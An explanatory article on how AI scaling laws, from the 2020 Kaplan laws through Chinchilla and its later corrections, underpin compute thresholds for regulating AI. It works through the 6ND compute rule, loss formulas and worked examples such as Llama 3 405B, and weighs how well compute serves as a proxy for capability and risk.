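# Scaling laws as the reason for regulating AI by training compute

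## Training compute, loss and the argument that links them to capability

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on the developer of an AI model once the computation used to train the model passes a stated amount. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and in the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had one of 10^26. Developers whose models exceed a threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or protect it against theft. These duties address concerns about what the finished model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network, but a count of operations measures only the computation used in training. Lawmakers' reason for using this measure comes from research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error as a function of its size, its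 training data or its training compute.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a huge body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

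Loss is a model's average error in predicting each next token of a long test text, so lower is better. It is also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is 2.3 at a probability of 10 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent and zero at 100 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10, which makes it about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Loss and perplexity always rise and fall together, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats them as equivalent.

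No model reaches a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. Loss also depends on the test text and on how the model's designers split text into tokens, so anyone comparing two models has to allow for both. The figure describes the model at the end of pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

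### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

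For a dense transformer, the type of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

People often approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this formula by counting the operations needed for one token. In the forward pass, each parameter is multiplied by an incoming number and the result is added to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backward through the layers to find out how to adjust the parameters. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to about six per parameter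 for each token.

The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer must calculate two things. The first is how the loss would change if the layer's own parameters changed, which tells the program how to adjust them. The second is how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter and the whole cycle takes six. The first layer can skip the second calculation because no layer comes before it, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the ratio of backward to forward computation at 1:1 for that layer and 2:1 for the others, at least when the program handles text in large batches. This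 exception makes little difference to the total in a model with many layers.

Meta's Llama 3 405B is a convenient example because the company published its details. The model has 405 billion parameters, and the textbook chapter *Scaling laws* gives its pretraining data as 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25. The model would have stayed under the threshold if Meta had stopped after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

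One can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and that training typically achieves 20 to 60 percent of the peak. At 40 percent, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 67 days, a normal length for a large training run.

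The two methods do not always agree this well. Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates within 30 percent in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which give developers both methods and cite the 2020 paper for the 6ND rule. Errors of this size matter mainly to developers close to the threshold. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can lead to larger errors. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, and using the full count could overstate the compute several times over.

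The rule also implies that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. In the European Commission's worked examples, an unnamed model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a compute threshold runs as follows.

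1. More training compute gives lower loss.
2. Lower loss gives better performance on downstream tasks, the tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions or writing working code.
3. Better task performance brings greater potential for harm.
4. Training compute can therefore serve as the trigger for legal duties.

Heim and Koessler set out and defend this chain, though they say none of its correlations is perfect. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for one step does little to support the next.

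Experiments can test whether compute lowers loss. A laboratory trains many models of different sizes, fits a curve to their losses, and then checks the curve against a larger run that was not used in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues did the first two steps in 2020 and found smooth trends, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. Experiments like theirs hold most things fixed, including the laboratory, the main dataset and the family of designs. A law that regulates AI by training compute covers developers with different data and methods, so the claim also needs support from models that different organisations built in different years. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 such language models, in which larger training runs reached lower loss. The results show a good deal of scatter from differences in method and date, which an experiment would have removed.

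To test the link between loss and task performance, researchers need to measure both on the same models, across many models and tasks. Even if compute predicted loss perfectly, loss might not predict task performance, because loss is an average over all tokens and success on a task may depend on very few of them. In a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, the final figure counts for a thousandth of the average but can decide the whole mark. A model may lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation and place names without getting better at the problem. In a summary of the research, Erben and colleagues find a strong correlation between pretraining compute and loss, a weak one between compute and scores averaged over many tasks, and no reliable prediction of performance on an individual task.

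A training run cannot show whether better performance means more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to think it does. People can misuse a more capable model for more dangerous purposes, and more people will rely on it, so its failures do more damage. But they also list factors outside the model: how many people want to do harm and are able to, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an emergency. They also concede that better models are in some ways more accurate and robust, and that nobody yet knows whether this outweighs the growing stakes. Evidence linking performance to harm would have to come from studies of actual misuse, security analysis and incident records, and it is much thinner than the evidence on loss.

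Correlations also weaken along a chain. In the simplest case, where each quantity affects only the next one and does so linearly, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations between neighbours. With three links between compute and harm, a correlation of 0.9 at each link would give an overall correlation of 0.73, and a correlation of 0.7 at each would give 0.34. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the last link, the one to harm, but they show how Heim and Koessler can take the scaling laws seriously and still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

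Whether this correlation can justify a legal trigger is a practical question, which depends on whether compute works better than any other measure available at the same time. Heim and Koessler think it does, mainly because of timing. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will end up with a weaker model if its methods stay the same. The threshold also spares small firms, because by a deliberately optimistic estimate, the computing power for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and ten times that for 10^26.

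### What an inexact proxy can do

Regulating AI by training compute does not require compute to track danger closely. Other laws use rough measures in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although falling just short of that number does not make a platform safer. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out the thorough study only if it does.

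How much error is tolerable in a compute threshold depends on what happens to models above it. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold and the consequence is a notification and a round of tests, the developer loses some money and time. If the consequence is a ban, the same mistake does far more harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute may be used to select models for a closer look, but should not decide whether a risky activity can go ahead. Heim and Koessler likewise want compute to be a first filter and capability tests to determine most safety measures. A dangerous model below the threshold needs a different remedy, because the filter doesn't select it for testing. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate such a model on grounds other than compute.

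How accurate a proxy training compute must be for capability also depends on how it is used. It can be used to rank models of the same period, which requires only that the order be roughly right. The models with the most training compute this year will mostly be among the most capable this year. Compute can also be used to predict a particular ability, for example that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be able to find flaws in software. That requires a given amount of compute to correspond to a given level of a specific skill, even as methods change.

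The evidence is considerably better for using compute to rank models. Developers working at the same time know many of the same techniques, so differences in compute can show up as differences in capability. It probably helps that the companies with the largest computing budgets can also afford the best researchers and data. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of compute, but it doesn't make a list of the leading models less accurate, because the same few companies have all these advantages.

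Training compute is a less reliable guide to particular abilities. On GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. Erben and colleagues cite later work in which a model of 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent after specialised fine-tuning that took about 2 percent of its original training compute. An estimate of that model's ability based on its compute would have been badly wrong. The ranking of models by compute is less affected, because developers can generally apply a more efficient technique to large models as well as small ones.

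Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators to use compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. To keep covering every model with a certain dangerous ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach that ability. Covering the leading models instead means raising the threshold as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also raise the possibility of a threshold that adjusts automatically, staying one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace such a threshold would rise tenfold about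 every year and a half.

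## How loss falls with compute: the 2020 scaling laws

The evidence that more compute gives lower loss grew out of earlier work on training data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, studied models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team trained each kind of model on a small slice of its dataset, then on twice as much, and so on up to the whole. In all four fields the error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. For translation from German to English the cut was between 8 and 9 percent. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and its exponent is the steepness of the line. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the team measured exponents between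 0.07 and 0.35, so real models needed far more data for each improvement than the theory implied.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this approach to the size and training compute of language models.

### What Kaplan and colleagues trained

The training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Nearly all the models were transformers similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, and they ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. Kaplan and colleagues also varied the amount of text, from 22 million tokens to the full set, as well as the number and width of the layers, the length of the passages and the batch size.

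The network's shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. Model size, data and compute mattered much more, and loss followed the same trend with compute over about eight orders of magnitude.

A standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens, or 131 billion in total, so a model trained on the full set went through it nearly six times. By the 6ND rule, a run of that length takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The European threshold of 10^25 is more than 8,000 times that amount, and the American threshold of 10^26 is more than 80,000 times. Applying the 2020 results to models at these thresholds therefore requires a long extrapolation.

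### The three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for each factor that can limit a model's performance. In the table, L is the loss, N and D mean the same as in the 6ND rule, and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Limiting factor | Law | When it applies | Effect of a tenfold increase |
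|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample data, and training until the loss stops falling | Loss × 0.84 |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | A large model, and training until the test loss stops improving | Loss × 0.80 |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | The best model size for the budget, ample data and small batches | Loss × 0.89 |

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The law gives a loss of 2.66 (a perplexity of about 14) at one petaflop/s-day and 2.11 (a perplexity of about 8) at 100 petaflop/s-days.

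Compute has the smallest exponent partly because a developer has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model five times as large on twice as much data. Later work corrected this split in favour of more data.

### The effect of compute with the method held fixed

These results come from one family of models, trained on one kind of text with carefully chosen settings. For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues also trained some LSTMs, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones, so the curve depends on the network's design.

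Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lowered the error at every amount of data but left the slope unchanged. If the same is true of compute, a small improvement in method matches a large increase in compute. With an exponent of 0.050, a technique that lowers the loss by 5 percent at every scale is equivalent to using 2.8 times the compute, and one that lowers it by 10 percent is equivalent to using about eight times as much.

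Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss was somewhat higher there, but it fell in step with the loss on WebText2. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. The tests show little about the effect of better training data, since all the models were trained on WebText2. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues more generally that clean laws exist only for model size, a fixed distribution of data and the loss on that same distribution. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the compute in the formula is an abstract amount of work, regardless of how efficiently a real system does it.

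### Irreducible loss

With enough compute, the 2020 formulas give a loss as close to zero as one likes, although real text is never that predictable. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the law:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

They called L∞ the irreducible loss. It estimates the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. The other term is the reducible loss, the gap between the actual model's loss and a perfect model's. Only this gap shrinks as a power law.

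Henighan and colleagues found that this form also fitted images, video and mathematics problems, though with very different exponents. The compute exponent was 0.19 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 0.10 for images of 32 by 32, 0.14 for video, 0.17 for mathematics and only 0.048 for language. On the 8 by 8 images, models with about a billion parameters had almost reached the floor. For language, the losses of even the largest models of the time were still too far above the floor to give a meaningful estimate of it.

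A small fall in total loss can close much of the gap between it and the irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss is 1.7, a fall in total loss from 1.9 to 1.8 is only about 5 percent but closes half the gap. Henighan and colleagues argued that the last part of the gap may hold important information. When they fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures, performance kept improving even when the loss itself had nearly levelled off.

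### The predicted breakdown and later training runs

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their results, but they noticed that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other. The data law gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of text. Under their recipe, training data grew only as about the 0.26th power of compute, so this limit falls more slowly than the loss predicted by the compute law. With enough compute, the predicted loss would be lower than the data law allows.

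They put the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, for a model with about 10^12 parameters, trained on about 10^12 tokens to a loss of 1.7. They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but they expected their laws to fail at the crossing or earlier. They conjectured that a model at this point might have learned all the reliable information in text.

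The European threshold is about 12 times this estimate, and the American one about 116 times. Both are therefore beyond the point by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail, even if that point is ten times higher than they thought. Extended to 10^25 FLOP, the compute law gives a loss of 1.48, well below the 1.7 at which they thought the trend might level off.

OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, came close to the crossing, with about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Henighan and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 project for their language results and found an exponent of 0.048, very near the original 0.050. Later developers went well past the crossing, and in 2026 Raschka still saw no plateau in pretraining. But these developers used much more text per parameter, which removed the shortage that had produced the contradiction. Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, has less than half the parameters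 that Kaplan and colleagues expected at the crossing and was trained on more than fifteen times the data. The later runs therefore support the claim that loss keeps falling with compute, but they don't confirm the 2020 formula at that scale.

A developer can still extrapolate successfully from its own small models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It had built those models with the same methods as GPT-4, and a scaling law should work best when the methods stay the same.

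The best-known law with a floor for language comes from DeepMind's 2022 paper on its model Chinchilla. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, rewrites it in terms of compute alone, with C in FLOP:

L(C) = 1.69 + 514.5 / C^0.156 + 560.2 / C^0.1512

This gives a loss of 1.91 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26. Going from the European threshold to the American one lowers the total loss by less than 3 percent, whereas the 2020 law implies 11 percent. The gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by about 30 percent. The formula doesn't predict how much more a model can do as a result.

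### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory to explain any of their scaling laws, and that this made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

The simplest explanation is that models learn common patterns first and rare ones later, an intuition that *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* sets out. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common pattern in a text is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), for some positive a. A model that has learned the n most common patterns still makes mistakes on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^a, so the remaining error is a power law in n. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns the model can hold removes the same share of the remaining error, because the patterns left to learn are increasingly rare. The argument assumes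 that pattern frequencies have this kind of long tail. Word frequencies roughly do, but nobody has a list of everything a language model learns, so the assumption can't be checked for all the other patterns.

Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, looks inside the network instead. A model has to represent many more features of language than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In a network of width m, which uses m numbers to represent each token, this interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. Liu also finds that the layers reduce error mainly by averaging, much as the average of many rough measurements is more accurate than a single one. If designers increase depth and width in the same proportion, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/m becomes a power law in parameters with an exponent of one third. This is far steeper than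 the 2020 exponent of 0.076. Part of the difference may come from the early fits, which assumed that loss could fall to zero. Liu points out that this assumption biased their exponents.

The introductory post *Scaling laws* describes another theory from 2026, which derives the exponent for data from measurable statistics of the text itself. If the theory holds up, researchers could estimate part of a scaling law before training any models. For now, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, probably offers the most cautious reading. It treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one regime to another.

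### How fitting choices change the extrapolation

A curve can fit the available data very well and still go wrong a few orders of magnitude further on. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) uses a toy simulation to show how tricky fitting is. For a similar exercise, suppose the Chinchilla formula is exactly true and a laboratory measures losses of 3.00 at 10^19 FLOP and 2.34 at 10^21. The laboratory assumes that loss has no floor, draws a power law through the two points, and gets an exponent of 0.054, close to the one from 2020. Halfway between the points, at 10^20, the fitted curve differs from the true one by less than 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of 0.02 to 0.05 between repeated runs of the same model, so the laboratory might never notice its mistake. At 10^25, however, the true loss is 1.85 and the laboratory's prediction is 1.42, which is below the formula's floor.

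The compute exponent also depends on how batch size is treated. Kaplan and colleagues first got 0.057 from runs with a fixed batch size, then 0.050 after correcting for the computation that large batches waste. With 10,000 times more compute, the loss falls to 59% of its starting value under the first exponent and 63% under the second.

Another dispute concerns the learning rate, the size of the adjustment a training program makes at each step. Programs usually reduce it towards zero as a run ends, which makes the loss level off. Diogo Almeida, who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in 2026 that this had misled the 2020 team. 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* reports his complaint that models of every size got the same budget of about 130 billion tokens, and that the large ones stopped learning because the schedule had run out, which made it look as if more data would not help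 them. Weng discusses a more common explanation, that the 2020 results differ from Chinchilla's because the two teams counted parameters differently. Either way, the error affects the advice on how to divide compute much more than the finding that loss falls as compute grows.

Chinchilla's fit also had a problem. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data and found that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The floor of 1.69 is therefore less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Such problems are hard for outsiders to catch. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit, even though the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can change a paper's conclusions.

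Newer work tries to make the laws cover more conditions. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits the whole course of training instead of only the final loss, and includes some other measures of performance. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the standard laws describe training with plentiful data that the model sees only once. High-quality text is limited, so developers may have to repeat it. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied training on repeated data, retuning the settings for it and combining the predictions of several models. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, the best parameter count under their law is about 7,000 times that under Chinchilla's. With their recipe, loss kept falling as they trained with more compute on a fixed dataset, while with earlier recipes it eventually rose.

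## Chinchilla and the move from parameter count to training compute

For two years after the 2020 paper, AI companies put most of their extra compute into larger models, as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. The developers trained all three on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text was nearly constant, parameter count was a good stand-in for training compute.

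In March 2022, a DeepMind team concluded that these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reported on over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team found that developers should increase model size and training data in about equal proportion. Given a thousand times the compute, a developer following the 2020 paper would train a model about 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text, while one following the 2022 paper would increase both about 32-fold.

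### Finding the best split

On a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. A model that is too small can't capture enough of what the text contains, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to make use of its parameters. The compute-optimal size lies in between. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how it grows with the budget.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated how the best model size, the one with the lowest loss, grows with training compute. For one estimate, models of many sizes were each trained for four different lengths of time, and the run with the lowest loss was recorded at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. The best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50. For another, models of different sizes were trained on each of nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At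 every budget, loss fell and then rose as size increased, and the size at the lowest point grew with an exponent of 0.49.

Their third method was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. A / N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

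The formula also gives the best split of compute between parameters and data. By the 6ND rule, a developer on a fixed budget who adds 1 percent more parameters must train on about 1 percent less data. The split is optimal when the added parameters lower the loss as much as the missing data raises it, which happens when α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β / (α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues put this exponent at 0.46, a little lower than their other two estimates.

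"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also tested the 2020 law directly. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 law recommended a model with 4.68 billion parameters, and the paper's own law recommended 2.86 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. When they repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, the exponents for model size were 0.50 and 0.53.

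People usually remember the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute for a model with N parameters is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. A compute-optimal model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test the prediction at full scale, DeepMind trained a new model with roughly Gopher's compute budget. The three methods gave a best size for that budget of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and named the model Chinchilla. The table compares it with earlier models, using compute figures from the 6ND rule and losses from the fitted formula. MMLU is a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent.

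| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss by the formula | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.00 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.99 | not given |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 67.6% |

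Gopher's predicted loss consists of the floor of 1.69, a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little text, and 1 percent more data would have reduced the loss about four times as much as 1 percent more parameters. Chinchilla's size term is higher, at 0.08, but its data term is only 0.16.

Chinchilla's loss was 0.06 lower than Gopher's, and its test scores were considerably higher. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. On a reading test from school exams, it scored 82.3 percent against 71.6. The gap was much smaller on some tests of common sense, and the two models tied at 81.8 percent on one, PIQA. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that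 more than a year early, with only slightly more compute than Gopher.

Chinchilla outperforms Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so parameter count ranks the two models in the wrong order. A law that covered models above 100 billion parameters would have applied to Gopher but not to Chinchilla.

Training compute is a better measure because it puts the two models close together, but it doesn't explain the gap in their performance. It also misranks Chinchilla and Megatron-Turing NLG. Megatron-Turing NLG, the larger model, used 46 percent more compute, yet Chinchilla scored higher on five of the six tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues give both results, although the two models were given different prompts on one of those five. A compute threshold between 6 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP would have covered Megatron-Turing NLG but not Chinchilla, the stronger model.

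Chinchilla and Gopher differ in more than the split between model size and training data. Chinchilla used 17 percent more training compute by the 6ND rule, although a more detailed count in the paper puts Gopher at 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would reverse the order. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of training text. The new optimiser alone improved results in smaller experiments, so the split between size and data probably doesn't explain the whole gap in performance. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

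The Chinchilla formula predicts almost the same loss for GPT-3 and Gopher, but the two models score 16 points apart on MMLU. The formula includes only the number of parameters and tokens, and DeepMind fitted it to its own models and text, so it can't account for differences in data quality or in another company's methods.

Chinchilla performed better than Gopher, but its unprompted text was not noticeably more toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues had each model write 25,000 passages without a prompt and scored them with an automatic detector of toxic language. The average scores were nearly identical, 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla. This is limited evidence about the link between performance and harm, because offensive text is mild compared with the harms that compute thresholds target.

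### Replications and corrections

The error in Chinchilla's fitting program affected only the formula, and correcting it brought the three methods into agreement. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a graph in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They fitted the formula again to 240 runs and got:

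L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the other methods and DeepMind's own choice of 20. The corrected formula implies about 20, and its exponent for model size is 0.51. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the Chinchilla paper's range for this exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, since such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

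The corrected formula predicts losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap about half as large as under the original formula. Because Gopher's compute was poorly split, a compute-optimal model could have matched its loss with about a quarter of the compute according to the original formula, or about half according to the corrected one. For a regulator, this means that two models from the same laboratory could have the same loss even though one used two to four times as much compute as the other.

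Two papers examined why the 2020 and 2022 results differed. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the difference to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their counts. These make up a large share of a small model's total, about half in a model with 10 million other parameters. Their share shrinks as models grow, so a count without them rises faster than the true size. This makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial results for models as small as those of 2020, and counted parameters the 2020 way. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

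In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 setup and changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives their exponents for model size on one of their two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
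| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Instead keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up, with settings tuned to each model size | 0.50 |

The warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate is gradually raised. In the 2020 setup it lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, and on small compute budgets the best run would have ended before the warm-up did. The 2020 batch size was also too large for small models. Both choices made small models look less capable than they were or made them seem to need more data, which distorted the measured trend across model sizes.

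These results count against blaming the learning-rate schedule, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in 2022 and Diogo Almeida did again in 2026. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reproduced the Chinchilla result without reducing the learning rate at all. In Pearce and Song's experiments, training each model at several lengths with matching schedules slightly raised the exponent. The two papers give the causes different weight, but both conclude that the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.5 is right.

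Later work also supports the advice on how to split compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the result held up under various changes to the original analysis. The formula itself is less secure. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers still widely use the Chinchilla fitting method, although the starting values for its search are chosen entirely by heuristic. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws. On one full set of runs, its error was about half that of Chinchilla's formula within the fitted range, but hardly any smaller far beyond it.

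### Training past the optimum

Companies now routinely train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is consistent with the Chinchilla rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards.

A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each input or output token, so halving its size halves the computation per token. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss, and its training would take 30 percent more compute. The savings from running the smaller model would offset that extra compute once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. A service with 100 million users, each accounting for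 1,000 tokens a day, would process that many in less than a month. The smaller model also needs less memory, so it runs on cheaper machines.

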